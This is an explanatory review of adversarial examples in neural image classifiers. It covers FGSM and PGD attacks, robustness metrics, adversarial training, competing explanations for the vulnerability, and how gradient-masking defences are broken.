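# Adversarial examples in neural classifiers and defences that change the network's architecture

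## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness to it measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a neural classifier gives it the wrong label. A neural classifier is a program, built from layers of simple arithmetic units, that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a file is malware. Researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers that score very well on ordinary photographs can fail on the same photographs after the right faint change. Most proposed defences change how a network learns, but some change its architecture, meaning the design of its layers, connections and activation functions, in the hope that some designs are inherently resistant to attack. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), who use simulated evolution to design networks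 in *NERO-Net*, argue that research has largely overlooked inherently resistant architectures.

Adversarial examples matter wherever a classifier decides who gets access or what gets blocked. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, collect cases from face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by users trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. The computed perturbations in the research literature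 are therefore better treated as a worst-case test than as a description of current fraud.

### From pixels to a label

Most results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Software usually divides these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function f that takes this list of numbers, x, and returns one score per class. Its predicted label is the class with the highest score.

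The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the scores are, where y is the correct label and θ is the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

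An attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass.

### The discovery

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that made the network's answer f(x + r) equal l while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss towards the label l, and adjusted the weight until the network's answer became l.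 Vassilev and colleagues trace earlier attacks on simpler classifiers to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to two studies from 2004 that showed adversarial examples against linear spam filters. They also credit a group around Battista Biggio with independently finding a gradient-based attack in 2013.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every sample tried, in every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading image network, correctly labelled a random selection of photographs but classified altered versions of them as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

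Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The directions of change that fool a network are therefore rare, and an attacker must search for them.

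Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues made examples against a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. When they made examples against the second network and fed them to the first, it misclassified 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. These rates are modest, but they mean that an attacker can cause some errors in a network without having access to it.

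### What the attacker may change and know

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used set of guidelines, recommends that the threat model state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

The attacker's capability is usually defined as a limit on the size of the change, or perturbation. Nobody has a formula for whether a person would notice a change, so researchers use a norm instead, which measures the length of a list of numbers. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the perturbation may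 have.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main public leaderboard, set the budgets at which most results are now reported. For CIFAR-10 they are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the budget is 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, so the L2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter overall. However, the L2 budget lets the attacker move a single value by half its range if no other value changes, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

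These budgets are a convention. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A network that withstands all of them may still misclassify a rotated picture or a road sign with tape on it.

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that examples that fool it also fool the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. They also describe grey-box attackers, who might know the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do, but defences should be tested against white-box attacks, because a design that is safe only while it stays secret fails once the secret leaks. According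 to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke a series of published defences, any convincing threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the network.

### FGSM and PGD

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

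x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A small perturbation δ then changes the loss by the dot product of δ and the gradient. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, this change is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry. An input value with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, this one step made a good digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of the images.

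The loss of a real network is not a straight line, and a long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The table tracks three invented colour values on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 (8/255 on the 0–1 scale) and α = 2.

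| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Gradient at the original | +0.02 | −0.70 | −0.001 |
| **After FGSM** | 128 | 192 | 0 |
| PGD, random start | 123 | 195 | 9 |
| Gradient signs there | + | − | − |
| **After PGD step 1** | 125 | 193 | 7 |
| Gradient signs there | + | − | + |
| **After PGD step 2** | 127 | 192 | 9 |

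FGSM would take value C to −5, which is not a valid colour value, so C is set to 0. In the second PGD step, value B would reach 191, one below its lower limit, so the projection returns it to 192. Value C reverses direction in that step because the slope of the loss has changed sign since the first step. FGSM cannot account for this change because it computes the slope only once.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

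Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No one can check every perturbation, and the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical at scale. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because one successful perturbation is enough to show that an image fails, and a stronger attack might find more failures. The measured figure depends on the attack, so a score against FGSM is not comparable with a score against AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard minimum test.

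A second way of measuring robust accuracy gives higher numbers. In NERO-Net, Valentim and colleagues attack only the images that the network classified correctly beforehand, and report the fraction of those that it still classifies correctly. The best network from their search had 87% clean accuracy and, by this measure, 33% accuracy against FGSM. If the initial errors also count as failures, its accuracy against FGSM over the whole test set is 0.87 × 0.33, or about 28.7%.

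The gap between the two counts widens as clean accuracy falls, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and keeps 45 of them under attack, while another labels 60 correctly and keeps 36. The first network has the higher robust accuracy over all images (45% to 36%), but the second has the higher robust accuracy over the initially correct images (60% to 50%). A network that answers "cat" to everything is the extreme case. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, and no perturbation ever changes its answer, so its robust accuracy is 10% on the usual count, over all images, and 100% over the initially correct ones. Valentim and colleagues encountered this problem during their search, named it a "robustness trap", and penalised any network that put more than 90% of the images into one class.

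### Adversarial training

An obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this computationally practical by using FGSM, and cut their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they tested it with the same weak attack they had used in training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence on a firmer footing by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

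min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the training algorithm repeatedly takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, this takes roughly eight times the computation of standard training.

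The scheme depends on PGD coming close to the true inner maximum, which nobody can prove for a large network. As evidence that it does, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. At the larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples instead overfitted to that attack's narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

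On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same design after standard training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Black-box attacks reduced accuracy less. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples made using an independently trained copy of the network. It was 86.0% on examples made using a copy with standard training, so a test with only those examples would have shown almost no loss from the clean score.

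Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory", but it became the reference against which others measure their defences. The defence aims to resist all perturbations within the budget, not just one particular attack. Mądry and colleagues also published their code and invited others to break the networks. In 2020, Croce and colleagues described the defence as having withstood many thorough evaluations, while new attacks kept defeating other defences. Vassilev and colleagues listed it in 2025 as one of only three classes of defence that had proven resilient.

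Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, published up to 2024, with standard-trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean clean-accuracy gap to the matched standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
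| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of Bunzel's matches are approximate, because nobody had published a standard score for the exact architecture. When Bunzel kept only the exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity setting was 7.9 points, so the approximation does not explain the loss.

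## Why do small changes to the input fool a classifier?

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples but have not settled on one. Some explanations attribute them to the network's design, some to the data, and some to the training objective. Several could be true at once, and whether a better architecture would help depends on which ones are.

### Small changes that add up

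Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that small changes to the input fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers had previously blamed overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, Σ wᵢxᵢ. As in FGSM, an attacker who wants to raise the score moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the total shift is

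ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m

where n is the number of input values and m is the mean absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072, and at the usual budget of 8/255 the score moves by about 96m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel. The typical shift is then ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1.7m if all the weights have the same size and about 2.2m if they follow a bell curve. Both perturbations change every colour value by 8 steps, but the attacker's moves the score some 50 times as far. The ratio grows with the square root of n, so it doubles for an image with four times as many values.

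The argument explains why random noise is weak, and it implies that very simple models should fail too, which they do. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε at 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers choose components that are linear over long stretches because these are easy to train. The most common one, the ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, a deep network's class scores followed nearly straight lines over a wide range.

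Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a much less linear design, a network of radial basis function (RBF) units, each of which responds only to inputs near one stored point. FGSM still made it mislabel 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They then tried deeper networks with similar units, and every version that resisted attack fitted even its training data poorly.

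A shift of 96m is only dangerous if the gap between the classes is small by comparison. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task where the gap is large: telling all-white images (every value near +1) from all-black ones (every value near −1). A linear classifier with equal weights gives these images scores near +3,072m and −3,072m, and it withstands any perturbation of up to 0.9 per value. Linearity in many dimensions therefore does harm only when the classes are close together along the direction that the classifier uses. There is also evidence against linearity as the main cause in deep networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) notes that some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

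### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbations alter patterns the network uses to classify inputs. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. Because these patterns are faint, an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the input.

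"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this stricter condition.

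To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. They assigned each training image the next class in the list, so that every dog, for example, became a "frog". They altered each image using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 until the network gave the new label, and stored the altered image under that label. To a person, these look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a second network from scratch on this set alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

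The new network classified 43.7% of real images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 63.3% when the wrong labels were random instead of following a fixed rule. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with fixed-rule labels and 87.9% with random ones. The images labelled "frog" visibly showed only dogs, so whatever the network learned about real frogs must have come from the perturbations.

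Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on this set with standard training reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy after standard training on the original images.

The online journal Distill published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained weak traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only features with proven robustness. Trained on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% on clean test images, so leakage accounts for part of the 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-rule set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% on that set is the better evidence.

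In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the clean test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that something passes from one network to the other, but argued that it consists of useful features, in line with their original thesis.

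In a reply, Nakkiran modified PGD so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. These examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on them, with the same fixed-rule labels, also learned nothing about the real classes. It scored 2.5% on clean test images, while a network trained on ordinary PGD examples at the same budget scored 23.7%. So some adversarial examples are specific to one network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls these network-specific examples "adversarial bugs".

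*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to non-robust features, using methods that need no labels, such as contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same image. With contrastive learning, the non-robust images gave only 43% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. The worst of the four methods they tried reached 31%, while images reduced to robust features never fell below 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also retested the claim that training on a filtered dataset can make a network robust. After supervised training on such a dataset, robust accuracy was only about 12% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

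The first result does not undermine the mislabelled-image experiment, because most of this field studies attacks on supervised classifiers, and for those networks the hidden patterns do predict the label. The second result weakens the case that data alone can make a network robust.

### Errors in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for adversarial examples in a task that doesn't use photographs. They trained a network to classify points in 500 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison,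 the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that a sphere in many dimensions has nearly all its surface close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. In 500 dimensions, a random point on the unit sphere typically lies only about 0.045 above or below it. Suppose that a network mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and that all the errors sit in a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must still reach down to about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

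Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The trained networks came close to this limit, which means that their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

It is unclear how much of this reasoning about spheres applies to photographs. Ilyas and colleagues object that such limits cannot explain the whole problem, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on the same photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real image classes are too tightly clustered to meet the assumptions behind theorems of this kind. Higher resolution nevertheless made attacks less visible. On one dataset, the mean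 squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell about 15-fold as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose by about 60%. This pattern fits the linearity argument at least as well as the sphere argument.

### Too few training examples

Robustness may also take more data than accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), a linear classifier in this model needs a constant number of examples for good clean accuracy, but a number proportional to √d for comparable robust accuracy.

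An invented example shows where the square root comes from. Each of an input's 3,072 values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 3. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights still labels almost every new point correctly, because thousands of weak clues add up. But those weights are mostly noise. Their mean size is 2.5, when it would be 1 without noise, and an attacker can exploit all of it, so changing each value by 0.4 is enough to cancel the average score. If the classifier averages 55 examples, roughly the square root of 3,072, the noise in the weights shrinks and the attacker has to change each value by about 1.0, the most any classifier could withstand.

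Schmidt and colleagues showed that the gap in their model holds for any training algorithm and any family of models, and they found a similar gap in experiments on image datasets. Ilyas and colleagues consider this consistent with their own account, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image and so needs more images. However, they argue that a shortage of data does not explain why a new network can learn about the target class from perturbations.

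### Decision boundaries that run close to the data

Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture them as lying on a thin curved sheet, called the image manifold. Almost no training examples lie away from this sheet, so training barely constrains the decision boundary there.

In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed an explanation called boundary tilting, which Ilyas and colleagues summarise. Suppose the sheet on which the data lie is a straight line, with one class one unit to the left of the boundary and the other one unit to the right. If the boundary crosses the line at a right angle, an attacker must move a point by 1 to change its label. If the boundary tilts to an angle of 5° with the line, accuracy on unaltered inputs stays the same, but a step of 0.09 off the line is enough to change the label. Tanay and Griffin attributed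 the tilt to overfitting and suggested regularisation, which adds penalties during training to favour simpler functions.

Overfitting can make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 black and white images, 10% of which had the wrong label. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. By the time it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. But overfitting cannot fully explain why perturbations work on real photographs, since the mislabelled-image experiment shows that ordinary perturbations contain patterns that hold for new images.

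*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes a different shape for the decision boundary. In this model, the boundary stays close to the data manifold and bends around individual training images in shallow dimples, each just deep enough to classify its image correctly. The shortest path from an image across the boundary therefore leads straight off the manifold, in a direction that means nothing to a person. Adversarial training, on this account, makes the dimples deeper, whereas Ilyas and colleagues would say that it makes the network rely on different features. The dimple model does not easily explain the spheres result, in which Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself.

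### Features in superposition

A newer explanation comes from interpretability research, which studies what the units inside a network represent. Researchers there often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 features in that layer by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The overlap causes interference, which means that switching on one feature slightly switches on every feature that overlaps with it. On ordinary inputs the interference is small, and the network can learn to suppress it.

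An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and 99 of them each overlap with the remaining one, the target, by 0.2, which is about the smallest average overlap possible. Nudging each of the 99 by 0.05 in the direction that raises the target increases it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.99. This is almost as much as switching the target fully on, although the combined nudge has a Euclidean length of only 0.5.

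In very small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features each network stored by varying how often the features were active. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of stored features, except for a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features.

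Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, in several versions trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations of more robust classifiers better, which suggests that those classifiers have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

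The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is strong for the small networks and much weaker for ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed, so their result could also arise if superposition plays no part in causing the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. In the small networks studied there, the dropped features were the ones with the most interference, so the two explanations may describe one process. Stevinson and colleagues conclude in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

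### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even those with a different architecture or different training images. This would be hard to explain if the examples were accidents of a single network.

Goodfellow and colleagues think that networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier, so one perturbation lines up with the weights of all of them. They made adversarial examples against a deep network and tested them on a simple linear one. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network. Combining networks did not help much. Examples made against one member of a group of twelve gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples made against all twelve.

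More specifically, the features account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer best between networks that learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images that they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples also fit this pattern, since they did not transfer and networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

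Superposition can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. According to Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data develop similar interference. High-dimensional geometry implies that errors must be nearby, but doesn't explain why two networks should make the same ones. If boundary tilting comes from overfitting, we would, if anything, expect examples not to transfer between networks trained on separate data.

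Li and colleagues compared the effects of architecture and training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between two models with the same architecture when one was trained on labels and the other by contrastive learning. A new architecture trained with the usual method and data is therefore likely to have many of the same weaknesses as existing ones.

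### What a change of architecture could do

| Explanation | Where the cause lies | What a new architecture could do |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Components that stay linear over long ranges | Remove the problem, if a less linear network can still learn the task |
| Non-robust features | The data, and training that rewards accuracy alone | Help if the design keeps the network from using those features |
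| High-dimensional geometry | A small error rate in many dimensions | Help only by bringing errors close to zero |
| Too few examples | The size of the training set | Not close the gap, in Schmidt and colleagues' model |
| Boundary tilting | Overfitting | Help if the design favours simpler boundaries |
| Dimpled manifold | Training that fits the boundary closely around the images | Help only if the design keeps the boundary farther from the images |
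| Superposition | More features than dimensions | Help by storing fewer features or adding dimensions |

Of these explanations, linearity and superposition are the most useful to designers, but reducing either has drawbacks. Strongly non-linear networks are hard to train, as the RBF experiments show. Superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one, so Gorton and Lewis expect that removing it would reduce the network's capacity. Adding units might not reduce superposition, if the network uses them to represent more features.

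Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the problem to the final layer, which in most classifiers computes a weighted sum for each class. Wang replaced it with a rule that picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest to the input's, and the network kept much more of its accuracy under small perturbations, even without adversarial training. Wang argues that this is because distances change less, in relative terms, than weighted sums do. That cannot be the full reason, because both rules separate any two classes with a flat plane. The gain would have to come from where training places the planes and the features, or from an attack that worked less well on the new layer.

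Engstrom and colleagues doubt that any one component causes the vulnerability, because networks with all the standard components became more robust when only the training data changed. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2019, given the low AutoAttack scores that Li and colleagues measured. Adversarial training is stronger evidence for the same point, since it makes a defenceless network fairly robust without changing the architecture. Engstrom and colleagues do accept that architecture could matter, since perhaps only certain architectures can learn the non-robust features.

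Even an architecture that can represent the exact answer may not prevent adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues built such a network for the two spheres, using squared units. With unlimited fresh data, it learned to make no errors. When trained on one million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range, so adversarial examples remained. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued with standard training, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

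## How is a claimed defence put to the test?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a high score may just mean that the attack was weak. Many defences scored well in their authors' own tests but lost most of their robust accuracy when other researchers attacked them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

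### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, both attacks fail, although the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It offers little protection, because an attacker can often estimate a usable gradient in another way or search without one.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw is then a poor guide to the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when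 a defence runs an image through a network many times before classifying it. Backpropagation then multiplies so many factors that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on masking. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had chosen. The table gives some of the results.

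| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
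| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at the perturbation budget used for thermometer encoding. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust. The combined network had trained on a weak attack and so did not learn to withstand stronger ones.

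### Getting a usable gradient back

The standard way to attack a defence that shatters gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, from image to scores. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the step that shatters it with a smooth approximation. If that step leaves the image almost unchanged, as rounding and JPEG compression do, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input.

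An invented image has two colour values, A = 91 and B = 69, and a defence rounds each to the nearest multiple of 16. The classifier computes A − B − 20 from the rounded values and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if negative. A tiny change to A or B does not change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient from this image never changes the image. If the attacker treats the rounding step as the identity on the backward pass, the gradient of the score is +1 for A and −1 for B. To lower the score, the attacker reduces A and increases B in steps of 2, with a budget of 8.

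| | A | B | A rounded | B rounded | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 69 | 96 | 64 | 12 | cat |
| True gradient, after any number of steps | 91 | 69 | 96 | 64 | 12 | cat |
| Substituted gradient, step 1 | 89 | 71 | 96 | 64 | 12 | cat |
| Substituted gradient, step 2 | 87 | 73 | 80 | 80 | −20 | dog |

The first step doesn't change the score, which is one reason attacks of this kind often need more steps than ordinary PGD. The attacker must also keep the real rounding on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack either failed or became many times less effective.

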